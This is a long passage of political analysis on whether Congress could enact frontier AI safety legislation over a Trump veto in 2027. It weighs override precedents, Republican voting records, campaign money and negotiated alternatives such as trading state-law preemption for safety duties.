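Each step on the scale includes the duties of the steps below it. The table uses invented preferences of 3.5 for the fourth most willing Republican senator and 2.5 for the eleventh.

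| Strictness | What the bill adds | Fourth Republican (limit 7) | Eleventh Republican (limit 5) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Published frameworks and incident reports | Yes | Yes | Survives a veto |
| 4 | Compliance audits and whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | Survives a veto |
| 6 | Government-assigned assessors and corrective orders | Yes | No | Passes, then dies by veto |
| 8 | Compulsory government testing | No | No | Fails to get cloture |
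| 10 | A license before release | No | No | Fails to get cloture |

If Democrats wanted a bill at 8, they would have to weaken it to 6 to pass it and to 4 to override a veto. In this example, to win the seven extra senators they would have to give up the assigned assessors and the corrective orders, two of the main improvements in Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act. The result depends heavily on the eleventh senator's ideal. If it were only 1, Congress could not override a veto of even a bill that required little more than published frameworks.

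The model leaves out the political harm of voting against a President of one's own party. Suppose the eleventh senator weighs that harm as equal to 1.5 points of strictness. The strictest bill the senator would accept then falls from 5 to 3.5, so the audit bill at 4 fails as well. Weakening a bill helps only down to 1.5. The senator would still prefer a weaker bill than that to current law, but the improvement would be too small to justify a fight with Trump.

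Real bills also have more than one dimension. One senator could want strict testing and protection for state laws, while another could want weak testing and broad preemption, and no single scale can rank both. A different combination of provisions could therefore make a different senator the eleventh, which gives the drafters more room than the table implies.

### Bargaining before and after a veto

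Charles Cameron argued in *Veto Bargaining* (2000) that vetoes happen because Congress is unsure how much the President will accept, and because the President can gain from seeming harder to satisfy than he is. A veto makes his resistance more believable, and Congress may then send a second bill with more concessions. If everyone knew exactly what everyone else would accept, there would be hardly any vetoes, because Congress would send the President either a bill he would sign or one with enough votes to override him. Cameron found that vetoes were rare overall between 1945 and 1992, but Presidents facing a Congress run by the other party vetoed roughly one in five of the most important bills.

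A veto threat alone can have the same effect. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* points out that because overrides are rare, Congress usually has to accommodate the President before it passes a bill. Trump has been making general threats since the election. He posted a picture of a red hat with the word "VETO" on it and told Fox News that he would return Democrats' bills with "a nice stamp, veto". Lotz also quotes a White House spokeswoman who said he was willing to work with anyone. In Cameron's account the two messages are consistent, because a President who wants concessions has to seem willing both to veto a bill and to sign a better one.

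After a veto, Congress can drop the matter, attempt an override, pass a new bill that meets the President's objections, or send him the same bill again. It took the last course in 1995, according to *Congressional Overrides of Presidential Vetoes* (Sollenberger, 2004). On 3 October, President Clinton vetoed a bill to fund Congress itself, objecting to the timing because Congress had not yet finished funding the rest of the government. Both chambers then passed an identical bill, and he signed it on 19 November.

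A vetoed AI bill could start a negotiation in the same way if the override vote were close. If an override failed by three votes in the Senate, Trump would know that one more incident could supply the missing votes, and he might accept audits in exchange for preemption. If it failed by ten, he would have no reason to offer anything.

Democrats might also decide they gain more from a veto than from a weak law. Lotz reported that vetoes of popular bills could help their message in the 2028 election, after which they might control the White House too. Some bills that reach Trump may therefore be stricter than their sponsors expect to enact, and a failed override of such a bill would be weak evidence of a compromise's chances.

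### The record since 1789

The U.S. Senate's *Vetoes by President Donald J. Trump* counts 2,597 vetoes since 1789. That total leaves out Trump's two vetoes of December 2025, which bring it to 2,599. Congress has overridden 112 of them, or 4.3%. But 1,066 were pocket vetoes, which Congress could not override. It has overridden 7.3% of the 1,533 regular vetoes.

| President | Regular vetoes | Pocket vetoes | Overrides |
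|---|---|---|---|
| Reagan | 39 | 39 | 9 |
| George H. W. Bush | 29 | 15 | 1 |
| Clinton | 36 | 1 | 2 |
| George W. Bush | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| Obama | 12 | 0 | 1 |
| Trump, first term | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Biden | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Trump, second term so far | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Trump does not appear to have vetoed anything else in 2026. The Senate held no override votes between 8 January and 1 December. The House could have sustained a veto without a Senate vote, but there is no sign that it did.

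The six overrides since 2001 have a lot in common.

| Year | Bill | House vote | Senate vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Water projects | 361–54 | 79–14 |
| 2008 | Farm bill | 316–108 | 82–13 |
| 2008 | Farm bill, passed again after a clerical error | 317–109 | 80–14 |
| 2008 | Medicare payments to doctors | 383–41 | 70–26 |
| 2016 | Right of 9/11 families to sue foreign governments | 348–77 | 97–1 |
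| 2021 | Annual defense bill | 322–87 | 81–13 |

The smallest majority in either chamber on any of these votes was 73%, well above the 67% required. Members may be reluctant to cross a President until they expect to win, at which point many join together. An override on an AI bill with exactly 30 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators would be unusually narrow. Reaching 73% in each chamber, with everyone voting, would take 58 House Republicans and 17 Republican senators.

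Five of the six bills also provided money, public works or benefits that members could point to at home. The exception is the 2016 law, which gave victims a right to sue. Its subject is the closest of the six to that of a frontier AI bill, but the families of people killed on September 11 supported it, and Congress voted six weeks before an election. A frontier AI law would mostly prevent harm that has not happened yet, so it would have no comparable group of beneficiaries.

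### The defense bill for fiscal 2021

In December 2020, Congress passed its annual defense bill by 335 to 78 in the House and 84 to 13 in the Senate. Trump had threatened a veto because the bill did not repeal Section 230, a 1996 law that protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. He also objected to renaming military bases that honored Confederate officers and to limits on withdrawing troops from abroad. He vetoed the bill on 23 December.

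The House overrode him on 28 December by 322 to 87, with 109 Republicans in favor. The Senate followed on 1 January by 81 to 13, two days before that Congress ended. Only seven Republican senators voted to sustain the veto, including Cruz, Hawley, Kennedy and Paul, who have all since played a part in the debate over AI legislation.

This is the best evidence that Republicans in Congress will override Trump on technology policy if they have a strong enough reason. But 140 House Republicans had voted to pass the bill, and that support fell by about a fifth after the veto. If an AI bill lost Republicans at the same rate, it would need about 39 of them at passage to keep 30 for the override.

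The circumstances also favored Congress. It had passed a defense bill every year for almost six decades, and this one included pay for troops. Section 230 had little to do with defense, so Republicans could agree with Trump that it should be repealed and still vote for the bill. He had lost the election and had less than three weeks left in office when the Senate voted. In 2027 he would have up to two years left, and the bill's purpose would be to restrict AI developers.

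### The two bills of January 2026

Trump's first vetoes of his second term concerned two much smaller bills. One would have reduced what communities in Colorado had to repay for a water pipeline. The other would have added a village in the Everglades to land reserved for Florida's Miccosukee Tribe. Each chamber passed both bills by voice vote or unanimous consent, according to Ballotpedia's *Donald Trump*. Both had Republican sponsors in the House.

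In his veto messages, Trump objected to the cost of the bills, and in the second he also complained that the tribe had tried to obstruct his immigration policy. According to Axios' *Trump's first vetoes of second term reject bipartisan bills* (2025), he appeared to be using the veto to settle scores. E&E News' *Will Congress override Trump’s vetoes?* reported that after vetoing the pipeline bill he called Colorado's Democratic governor a "bad governor". When reporters asked whether the vetoes were a punishment, the White House referred them to Trump's written statements (Price and Kinnard, *Trump issues the first vetoes of his term*).

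Both bills had met no opposition in Congress, so an override looked possible. Rep. Lauren Boebert, the Colorado Republican who sponsored the pipeline bill, called it "completely non-controversial". Her Republican colleague Jeff Hurd told Price and Kinnard that he was "deeply disappointed". But the House sustained both vetoes on 8 January 2026, so the Senate did not vote.

The result shows that support for a bill at passage may not last through an override vote. No member had cast a recorded vote for either bill, so Republicans could change sides without contradicting their own record. Most of them also had little at stake in a Colorado pipeline, and Price and Kinnard had pointed out that many would be counting on Trump's support in the midterm elections. In terms of the strictness scale, most Republicans valued the bills too little to have even a small quarrel with him over them.

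An override would need at most 30 House Republicans in the new Congress, down from more than 70 in January 2026, when Democrats had 213 seats. The past failures are therefore less discouraging for supporters of an override. If Democrats stay united, a Republican rebellion that was too small to succeed in January 2026 could be large enough in 2027.

### The Russia sanctions law of 2017

The threat of an override is sometimes enough to make a President sign a bill. In July 2017, Congress passed a law that imposed sanctions on Russia, Iran and North Korea and let Congress review any attempt by the President to lift those on Russia. The House vote was 419 to 3 and the Senate vote 98 to 2. Trump's administration had opposed the limits on his discretion, but he signed the bill on 2 August. In a signing statement, he called it "seriously flawed" and argued that parts of it were unconstitutional.

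A veto would only have brought Trump a public defeat. Something similar happened in November 2025 with a bill that required the Justice Department to release its files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Trump had resisted the bill for months. He changed his position when it became clear that House Republicans would vote for it, and signed it after the House passed it 427 to 1 and the Senate passed it by unanimous consent.

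Neither law appears in the statistics on overrides, although both passed against the President's original wishes because Congress had the votes. This may be a more realistic route for a frontier AI bill than an override. Once Trump expected to lose, he could sign the bill, claim credit for it and avoid making his party choose between him and the bill. But the majorities he gave in to on those two laws were nearly unanimous. He would be much less certain to give in to 68 senators, because changing two votes would save his veto.

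### Why the success rate is a poor forecast

The 7.3% success rate covers only bills that Presidents chose to veto. Presidents veto bills when they expect to win or do not mind losing, and they sign many bills if Congress would certainly override them. Leaders of Congress also avoid spending time on bills they expect to die. The rate is therefore not the probability that an AI bill could become law against Trump's wishes.

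Recent attempts are an especially poor guide to an AI bill's chances. Congress has tried to override 23 vetoes since 2017 and succeeded once. But 20 of the 22 failures concerned joint resolutions, mostly on military action, arms sales or federal regulations. Special rules let the Senate pass nearly all of these by a simple majority, so many never had close to two-thirds support. The closest failed attempt in Trump's first term was a 53 to 36 Senate vote, seven short of the number needed. A frontier AI bill would normally have the support of at least 60 senators before it reached him.

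Large opposition majorities have helped less with overrides than their size would suggest. After the 1974 elections, Democrats held 291 House seats, enough to override President Ford's vetoes in the House without Republican votes, though they still needed some in the Senate. Congress overrode only 12 of his 48 regular vetoes, partly because Democrats did not always vote together. George W. Bush faced much smaller Democratic majorities in his last two years, and Congress overrode 4 of his 11 vetoes in that period. Two cases are too few to estimate the odds of an override in 2027, but they suggest that a bill's content matters at least as much as the size of the majority.

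Parties have also become more loyal to their Presidents since the 1970s, so Ford's record overstates the chance of an override today. But Trump cannot run again, and his influence may decline. Jonathan Lewallen, a University of Tampa political scientist who studies veto threats, told Lotz that they may become less effective over the next two years.

A vote held before Trump takes a position will therefore be weak evidence about an override, however large the majority. A recorded vote after he has threatened a veto would be much better evidence, because Republicans who voted yes would already have taken some of the political risk. If 30 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate voted yes after such a threat, an override could succeed, though the votes the defense bill lost suggest that the AI bill's supporters would want eight or ten more in the House to be safe.

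## Which Republicans might vote to override

No Republican in Congress has voted on a frontier AI bill that Trump had threatened to veto. Any estimate of where the 30 House and 11 Senate votes might come from therefore depends on indirect evidence. A member's position is stronger evidence if the member risked something by taking it.

| Evidence | Cost to the member | Best example | Republicans it identifies |
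|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded vote against Trump's wishes | High, because he can punish it | Committee vote on AI chip exports, January 2026 | Most of those on one House committee |
| Sponsorship of a binding bill | Moderate, because the bill may never reach a vote | AI Kill Switch Act | Six in the House, two in the Senate |
| Public statement | Low, because the member can reinterpret it | Tillis's rejection of the word "hoax" | A few more, some of whom are leaving |
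| Opinion of voters at home | None | Polls that favor safety rules | Nobody by name |

### Votes on chips

Republicans have defied Trump on AI most clearly over chip exports. On 21 January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2, with one member voting "present", for a bill to require export licenses for certain AI chips. Roll Call (2026) reported that the White House opposed the bill and that Trump had said he would allow Nvidia to sell AI chips to China.

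Nine days earlier, the full House had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department control foreigners' use of American chips over the internet. The vote, under suspension of the rules, was 369 to 22, with 39 members not voting, according to the Congressional Record. Chemical Facility Security News' *HR 2683 Passes in House* (2026) reported that all 22 opponents were Republicans. Democrats held 213 seats, so at least 156 Republicans voted yes.

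These numbers are far above 30, but they are weak evidence of how Republicans would vote on rules for American developers. Trump and Speaker Johnson cite competition with China as a reason to oppose such rules, but it is also a reason to keep chips from Chinese companies. A Republican could therefore consistently vote for restricting Nvidia's exports and against requiring audits of OpenAI.

Republicans also voted for some chip bills without defying Trump. The Chip Security Act, which would require chipmakers to add features that detect smuggling, passed the same committee 42 to 0, according to *Bipartisan Huizenga Legislation to Curb AI Chip Smuggling Passes Committee*, from Rep. Bill Huizenga's office. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's announcement, Republicans presented the bill as support for Trump's AI Action Plan. Huizenga, its Michigan sponsor, lost his seat in November.

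Republican support for chip controls grew late in the year, after the revelations about Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* described many Republicans as ready to back tighter limits. The defense bill that a senior House Republican released on 8 December would give Congress power over advanced chip exports (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). But even on this subject, members wanted the President's consent. On 3 December, the Washington Sun ran the headline *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*.

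### The 99 to 1 vote on state laws

Supporters of regulation often cite the Senate's 99-1 vote on 1 July 2025 for an amendment removing the moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill (Senate Commerce Committee, *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*). Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, and Maria Cantwell proposed the amendment.

The margin exaggerates the opposition to the moratorium. Ted Cruz, its main champion, voted to remove it, according to MeriTalk. WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states* reported that he had negotiated a compromise with Blackburn and said it would have "passed easily" if she had not backed out. By the time of the vote, the moratorium had already lost, and senators had nothing to gain by defending it.

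Voting to remove the moratorium also carried little political risk for Republicans. Cruz said that Trump had called the compromise "a terrific agreement", so Trump wanted some version of the moratorium. But he wanted the budget bill more, and removing the moratorium made that bill easier to pass. Arkansas's Republican governor, Sarah Huckabee Sanders, a former Trump press secretary, called the result a win for the President's bill.

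More importantly, a senator who votes to let states regulate AI may still oppose regulation by Congress. The table shows how senators with different views would probably vote on the moratorium and on two kinds of federal law.

| Senator's view | Remove the moratorium? | Federal floor? | Federal ceiling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government at any level should regulate AI | Yes | Yes | Only if the federal rules are strong |
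| States should decide for themselves | Yes | Probably not | No |
| The country needs one set of rules | No | No | Yes |
| Nobody should regulate AI | No | No | Perhaps, to get rid of state laws |

The 99 to 1 vote does not show which Republicans belong to the first group, whose votes an override needs, and which belong to the second. Blackburn does not fit neatly into either group. She said Congress should not block state laws until it had passed "federally preemptive legislation" on children's safety and privacy, so she objected more to the timing of preemption than to preemption itself.

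Thom Tillis cast the only vote to keep the moratorium in 2025, but he wants Congress to codify some industry standards. He is therefore more open to a federal law than many of the 99 senators who voted against the moratorium, even though his vote made him look the most hostile to regulation. He will have left the Senate before the new Congress votes on such a law.

### Votes on children's safety and data centers

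The KIDS Act is a closer precedent for a frontier bill because it regulates what technology companies do in the United States. One provision would require AI chatbots to disclose that they are not human, according to The Record. The House passed the bill 267 to 117 on 29 June 2026. The vote used a fast-track procedure that requires two-thirds of those voting, according to SAN's *Parents get tools, critics see risks in House online safety bill*, so the bill received 11 more votes than the 256 it needed.

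The sponsors won that support by giving up preemption. An earlier version that contained it cleared committee in March by only 28 to 24, with every Democrat opposed, according to Axios' *House GOP advances kids' online safety package* (2026). The final version let states adopt stricter protections and left out language displacing state AI laws, POLITICO reported. Some Republicans voted no because they saw even this version as federal overreach into state authority, according to Legis1. The second group in the table would probably vote the same way.

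At least 50 House Republicans must have voted for the bill, even if every House Democrat did. That was about 23% of House Republicans, and the same share of the new Republican conference would be 40 members. If a fifth of those 40 withdrew their support after a veto, as happened with the defense bill in 2020, 32 would remain, just enough to override.

An override is possible by this calculation, but the calculation is probably too optimistic. Trump had not threatened to veto the KIDS Act, although the White House was then trying to unite Congress behind preemption, according to Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026). Protecting children is also more popular with Republicans than auditing AI companies.

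A law on energy permits shows what Republicans will accept as part of a larger deal. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) speeds up approval of pipelines and power lines, and makes large data centers pay for the grid upgrades they need. *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026) reports that, according to the office of Democratic sponsor Martin Heinrich, this could cost them $35 billion more over ten years than current policy. The Senate passed it by 62 to 33 on 19 November, with only two Republicans, Josh Hawley and Mike Rounds, opposed. The House then passed it by 249 to 176, according to *Federal bill boosting energy grid, data center buildout heads to Trump's desk* (Boudreaux, 2026).

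Republicans therefore voted to impose a large cost on the AI industry, but Trump wanted the rest of the bill and signed it. Neither vote reached two-thirds. On the day Trump signed it, the Senate agreed without objection to exempt some data centers from the charge, according to *Congress Is Fast-Tracking A New BAAJA Data-Center Loophole* (Johnson, 2026).

### The sponsors

Six House Republicans and two Republican senators have sponsored or cosponsored the main bills that would bind AI developers or set national standards for AI agents.

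| Member | Bill | Limits as evidence about an override |
|---|---|---|
| Reps. Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Erin Houchin | FRONTIER Act, July text | The text includes preemption, which Trump wants |
| Rep. Nathaniel Moran | AI Kill Switch Act; AI Incident Reporting Act | None has come to a vote |
| Rep. Celeste Maloy | SAFE AI Act | Only an outline so far |
| Rep. Mike Lawler | Stop Rogue AI Act | Concerns standards for agents more than duties on developers |
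| Sen. Josh Hawley | Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill; AI LEAD Act | He has retreated under pressure from Trump before |
| Sen. John Kennedy | AI Emergency Button Act | Contains a single duty |

Even if all six representatives sit in the new House, supporters will need 24 more votes there. Hawley's term runs until January 2031 and Kennedy's until January 2029, so supporters are nine votes short in the Senate. Chuck Grassley, who wrote the AI whistleblower bill, could be a third Republican senator in favor. John Thune and Cruz would bring the total to five if their unreleased draft contains binding duties and they are willing to override a veto of it.

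The three sponsors of the FRONTIER Act took less political risk than it may now appear. They introduced it on 23 July, seven weeks before Trump's "hoax" post and just after the Hugging Face break-in. Houchin said that such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors", according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. All three also praised the bill for protecting American leadership or innovation. Obernolte has not joined Trahan's revision, so his sponsorship of the July text is weak evidence that he would vote to override a veto of the stricter version.

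Hawley has taken more risk than anyone else on the list. He and Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their testing bill the day after Trump's post. But he presented the bill as an extension of Trump's policy, telling Roll Call that the administration was already doing some testing informally and that he wanted to "put a little more process around it".

An episode from January 2026 suggests how Hawley might behave after a veto. He was one of five Republican senators who voted to advance a resolution limiting military action in Venezuela. Trump said that none of the five should ever hold office again. Six days later Hawley and Todd Young of Indiana, neither of whom faced an election that year, switched sides, and Vice President Vance broke the tie to defeat the resolution.

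### What Republican leaders have said

Republican leaders were not organizing support for any frontier bill in September. Thune described his draft with Amy Klobuchar as the "right approach" but was unsure whether it would gain support. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican senator, did not expect any proposal to reach a vote, partly because little time remained before the election. Cruz hoped to hold a committee session on AI legislation but doubted that the parties could agree. Republican senators barely discussed AI at their weekly policy lunch. Two weeks later, the bipartisan talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

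In the House, Johnson has been more openly opposed. He kept AI bills off the floor before the recess. Some Democrats had asked him to delay the recess until Congress passed safeguards, CBS News reported in *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*.

These positions will matter less from January, because Republican leaders will no longer control which bills get a vote, but the leaders will still be able to press their members to sustain a veto. Thune may be the most important of them. He has worked with a Democrat on AI for more than one Congress, and if he supported an override, cautious Republican senators could vote for it without defying their leader.

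Another serious incident could also change some minds. Solender pointed out that Congress passed large bipartisan laws on infrastructure, semiconductors and guns after the crises of 2020 and 2021. But President Biden supported all three, so the Republicans who voted for them did not have to override a Republican President.

### What Republican voters think

Republican voters favor AI regulation more than their representatives' votes would suggest. In April and May 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 adults whether the priority should be to keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, or to develop AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer rules. Overall, 80% chose the rules and 9% chose speed. Among Republicans, 79% chose the rules.

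The question is useful because it mentioned a downside, but it left out the one Trump emphasizes, falling behind China. Gallup also asked it more than a year before he called the warnings a hoax. Republicans who support "rules" may not support a particular law, because they may think the administration can handle AI without one. In another 2025 survey, by the Pew Research Center, 54% of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36% of Democrats.

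Republican voters' support for a bill could also fall if Trump campaigned against it. In a study titled *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), the political scientists Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope told some survey respondents that Trump supported a policy, then asked for their own view. Many Republicans moved toward his supposed position, whether it was conservative or liberal.

Voters' opposition to data centers helped Democrats win in November, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026). But people who object to higher electricity bills may not care whether a developer reports an escaped agent within 72 hours. A Republican could satisfy them by voting for BAAJA.

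Even a popular bill may not win enough votes from the President's party to override a veto. In October 2007, President George W. Bush vetoed an expansion of children's health insurance that about seven in ten Americans supported. The House vote to override was 273 to 156, 13 votes short of the required two-thirds. Only 44 Republicans, about 22% of those who voted, supported the override.

In the new House, though, 22% of Republicans would be 39 votes, nine more than supporters need. Republican support for the health bill also fell by only one vote after the veto, from 45 to 44. This is an encouraging precedent for an unpopular President's last two years, but the health bill gave families a benefit they could see, and House Republicans were less loyal to Bush in 2007 than they have been to Trump.

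### Primaries and campaign money

Trump's main threat against a Republican is to endorse a primary challenger. Of the ten House Republicans who voted to impeach him in January 2021, four lost their primaries in 2022 and four retired. In June 2025, Trump threatened to back a primary challenger to Senator Tillis, who opposed the budget bill, and Tillis announced his retirement the next day. An override vote on AI would probably anger Trump less than impeachment did, but members cannot be sure of that before they vote.

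The 2026 results may have strengthened this threat. Republicans in competitive districts had the most reason to distance themselves from Trump, and many of them lost. Most of those who remain hold safer seats, where the primary is harder to win than the general election. Supporters therefore need fewer Republican votes than before, but the remaining Republicans are probably more loyal to Trump.

The threat is weaker in the Senate. Fewer than half of the 44 Republicans have terms that end in January 2029, and the rest will not face primaries until after Trump has left office. In the House, a majority can postpone an override vote, so supporters could schedule it after the filing deadlines for the 2028 primaries, when it would be too late for new challengers to enter.

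Industry money adds to the pressure through super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest AI network, Leading the Future, gets much of its money from an OpenAI executive and OpenAI investors. Stan (2026) writes in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that AI super PACs aimed to block state AI rules and punish the politicians who promote them. A rival network, Public First, supports safety rules and has received money from Anthropic.

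*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) traced the two networks' spending, which totaled $50.7 million in primaries, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Of that, $21.3 million was spent supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, the Democrat who wrote New York's RAISE Act. He lost his congressional primary in June.

Most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost in November, as did the South Carolina candidate who was the groups' biggest general-election bet, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Public First called the results "a crushing blow" to the AI industry's campaign against regulation, though it had an obvious interest in that conclusion.

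AI and cryptocurrency super PACs together spent $250 million and lost nine of the first twelve competitive races decided, according to White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026). About $170 million of that came from the crypto industry, as she calculated in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026). Republicans also lost heavily across the country, so the results do not show that voters punished candidates for taking AI money.

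They also do not prove that the money cannot hurt a Republican who votes to override. Crypto groups did much better in competitive primaries, where $30.8 million of their $48.5 million went to winners. Leading the Future still had $34 million shortly before the election. A few million dollars spent in a low-turnout primary could worry a member who is nearly certain to win in November.

### Executives who ask for rules

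Some of the industry's leaders want regulation, which should make it easier for Republicans who worry about hurting business to vote for an override. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described how their warnings met resistance in Washington. The requests made Trump suspicious. In his September post, he asked when leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them.

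Republicans also hear conflicting messages from the same companies. OpenAI has called for mandatory national legislation, while one of its executives and some of its investors have financed a network that opposes state rules. An executive's general support for regulation would do little to win an override vote. Several developers could help much more by endorsing the specific bill, asking Republicans to override the veto and promising to support those who did.

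### Democrats who would reject a weaker bill

Concessions to Republicans could also lose Democratic votes. Roll Call reported that preemption had made the FRONTIER Act unpopular with some Democrats, although Hakeem Jeffries, the party's House leader, cited Trahan's work as an example of what Democrats were doing on AI.

In September, Democratic senators blocked a Republican bill on data centers' energy costs because it did not go far enough, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*. Two months later, 15 of them voted for BAAJA, which included a charge for grid upgrades. They may conclude that holding out for a stronger bill works. But BAAJA also gave Republicans the faster permits they wanted, and Trump was willing to sign it.

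## Ways to enact a law without an override

On 2 November 2026, the day before the midterm elections, Trump told a *New York Post* podcast that he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost Congress. He expected Democrats to tire of this after a month or two, when "they come over, and you make a deal". *Trump says he'll become 'Mr. Veto' if Democrats win midterms* (Sanders, 2026) quotes a second remark to the same effect. If he meant it, the veto is an opening position in a negotiation. An override needs 11 Republican senators, but a bill that he signs needs only four, for cloture, and may need no House Republicans.

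Other presidents have bargained this way. President Clinton vetoed a Republican welfare overhaul in December 1995 and January 1996, then signed a third version that August. The bargaining took more than eight months and, unlike Trump, Clinton was running for reelection.

### What Trump would want for his signature

The White House's legislative framework of March 2026 is the closest thing to a list of its demands. According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026), the White House asked Congress to preempt state laws on developers' liability, shield developers from lawsuits and avoid creating a new federal rulemaking agency. The law firm Proskauer noted that the White House wanted all this enacted by the end of 2026.

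The two sides already agree on many of the laws states would keep. According to Steptoe, another law firm, the framework would let states keep their general laws and their rules on child safety, fraud and government purchasing. The July text of the FRONTIER Act has similar exceptions, so the two sides mainly disagree about the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois.

Preemption gives Democrats strong leverage because Trump needs Congress to get it. Sanders reported that Trump's aides were studying what he could do without Congress, but no executive order can displace a state law. Democrats could grant some of his other wishes while conceding little, such as using his term "super intelligence" in the statute or giving the rulemaking to the existing testing center, CAISI, instead of a new Under Secretary. A shield from lawsuits would be a much larger concession, because it would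 take away victims' main remedy.

### Trading preemption for safety duties

A negotiated bill would probably go through four stages:

1. House Democrats pass a bill with strict duties and a federal floor.
2. Senate Democrats look for four Republicans. Cruz has said that federal standards must also deal with the "patchwork of state laws", so bargaining over preemption may begin here.
3. Trump vetoes the bill or threatens to, and the White House names its price.
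4. Both chambers pass a version that displaces some state laws, and Trump signs it.

Democrats who object to preemption could stop the bill at the last stage, but it would take many of them. If 60 House Democrats and 15 Democratic senators voted no, the bill would need the votes of 18 House Republicans and 19 Republican senators. With the same defections, an override would need 90 House Republicans and 26 Republican senators.

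Democrats could sensibly accept a federal ceiling only if the bill added something the state laws lack, such as corrective orders or government-assigned assessors. A ceiling that only repeated the duties in state law would leave the public worse off than no deal, because a hostile administration would be in charge of enforcing them.

### Writing the Accord into law

Congress could instead make the White House Accord compulsory, including its internal controls, outside audits and board review. Trump has signed the document, which acknowledges that laws may eventually follow, so he would find it awkward to call the same steps an attack on the industry. The six companies also have a commercial reason to support a statute, because it would impose the same costs on rivals that never signed.

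The Super Intelligence Force is due to finish its 120-day review in mid-February 2027. Committees could hold hearings on its conclusions, draft the bill in the spring and ask the companies to endorse it. Four Republican senators would still have to vote for cloture. The companies might reply that they are already complying and need no law. That argument would be much weaker if one of them missed a deadline.

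The main risk is that the statute would be as weak as the Accord, with developers choosing their own auditors. Giella quotes Sam Altman as endorsing one improvement, independent evaluators with "employee-like access", and promising that OpenAI would provide that access. Congress could require it in the bill and penalize developers that refuse.

### The defense bill as a vehicle

Leaders often attach unrelated measures to a must-pass bill, one that Congress and the President are both under pressure to enact. The US House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has separate divisions for water projects, forests and the State Department. Shepardson and Freifeld put its length at more than 4,000 pages. It also contains three measures on AI chips:

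- The AI Overwatch Act would ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months, give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips, and require licenses for remote access to chips.
- The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require tracking of exported chips.
- The MATCH Act would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

A similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, failed a year earlier. Nvidia, with White House backing, persuaded Congress to drop it from the previous defense bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). This time House and Senate leaders agreed to include all three bills, but they still needed the consent of Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, who gave it on 3 December. The sponsors had also softened the MATCH Act to let foreign companies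 service restricted machines in China with American permission.

The chambers had begun far apart on the defense bill itself. In July the House passed its version by only 216 to 212, with nearly all Democrats opposed because of the war in Iran (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). House Republicans also arranged to attach the SAVE America Act, which would tighten voter identification rules. Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's version of the defense bill a week earlier, and Senate Republican leaders lacked the votes for the SAVE America Act. The act is not among the nine divisions of the compromise text that House Republicans released on 8 December.

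As of 9 December, neither chamber had voted on the compromise. It was headed to the House Rules Committee, which sets the terms of debate, and then to the floor of each chamber, according to The News International's *US defense bill proposes new AI chip export curbs on China* (2026). Vance had called that week for stricter safeguards for American technology, which is modest evidence that the chip measures would not provoke a veto.

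Congress could impose duties on frontier developers through the next defense bill, which it will write during 2027. Including them would require consent from the leaders of the armed services committees, the party leaders and the committees that normally handle the subject. For most frontier provisions, that includes the Senate Commerce Committee, where Cantwell is in line to take over from Cruz as chair. Negotiators customarily consult the senior minority member too, so Cruz could still hinder the effort.

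Compulsory testing would fit best in the defense bill, which already has a division on the Energy Department's national security work where Congress could put the Hawley–Blumenthal program. Trump could stop the program only by vetoing the whole bill, as he did with the one for fiscal 2021. But nervous congressional leaders might remove a disputed provision before the bill reached him, as happened to the GAIN AI Act.

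Trump's allies have failed with this method too. In December 2025 Congress kept preemption out of the defense bill despite what Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* (2025) described as intense pressure from the White House and the industry. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* blamed the lack of a meaningful federal standard to accompany preemption. This supports the idea of trading preemption for strict duties, since neither has had the votes to pass on its own.

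### Why budget reconciliation would not work

Budget reconciliation is a procedure for tax and spending bills that limits Senate debate, so a bill can pass by a simple majority without cloture. Democrats could use it without any Republican votes, but the President can veto a reconciliation bill like any other, as Clinton did in December 1995.

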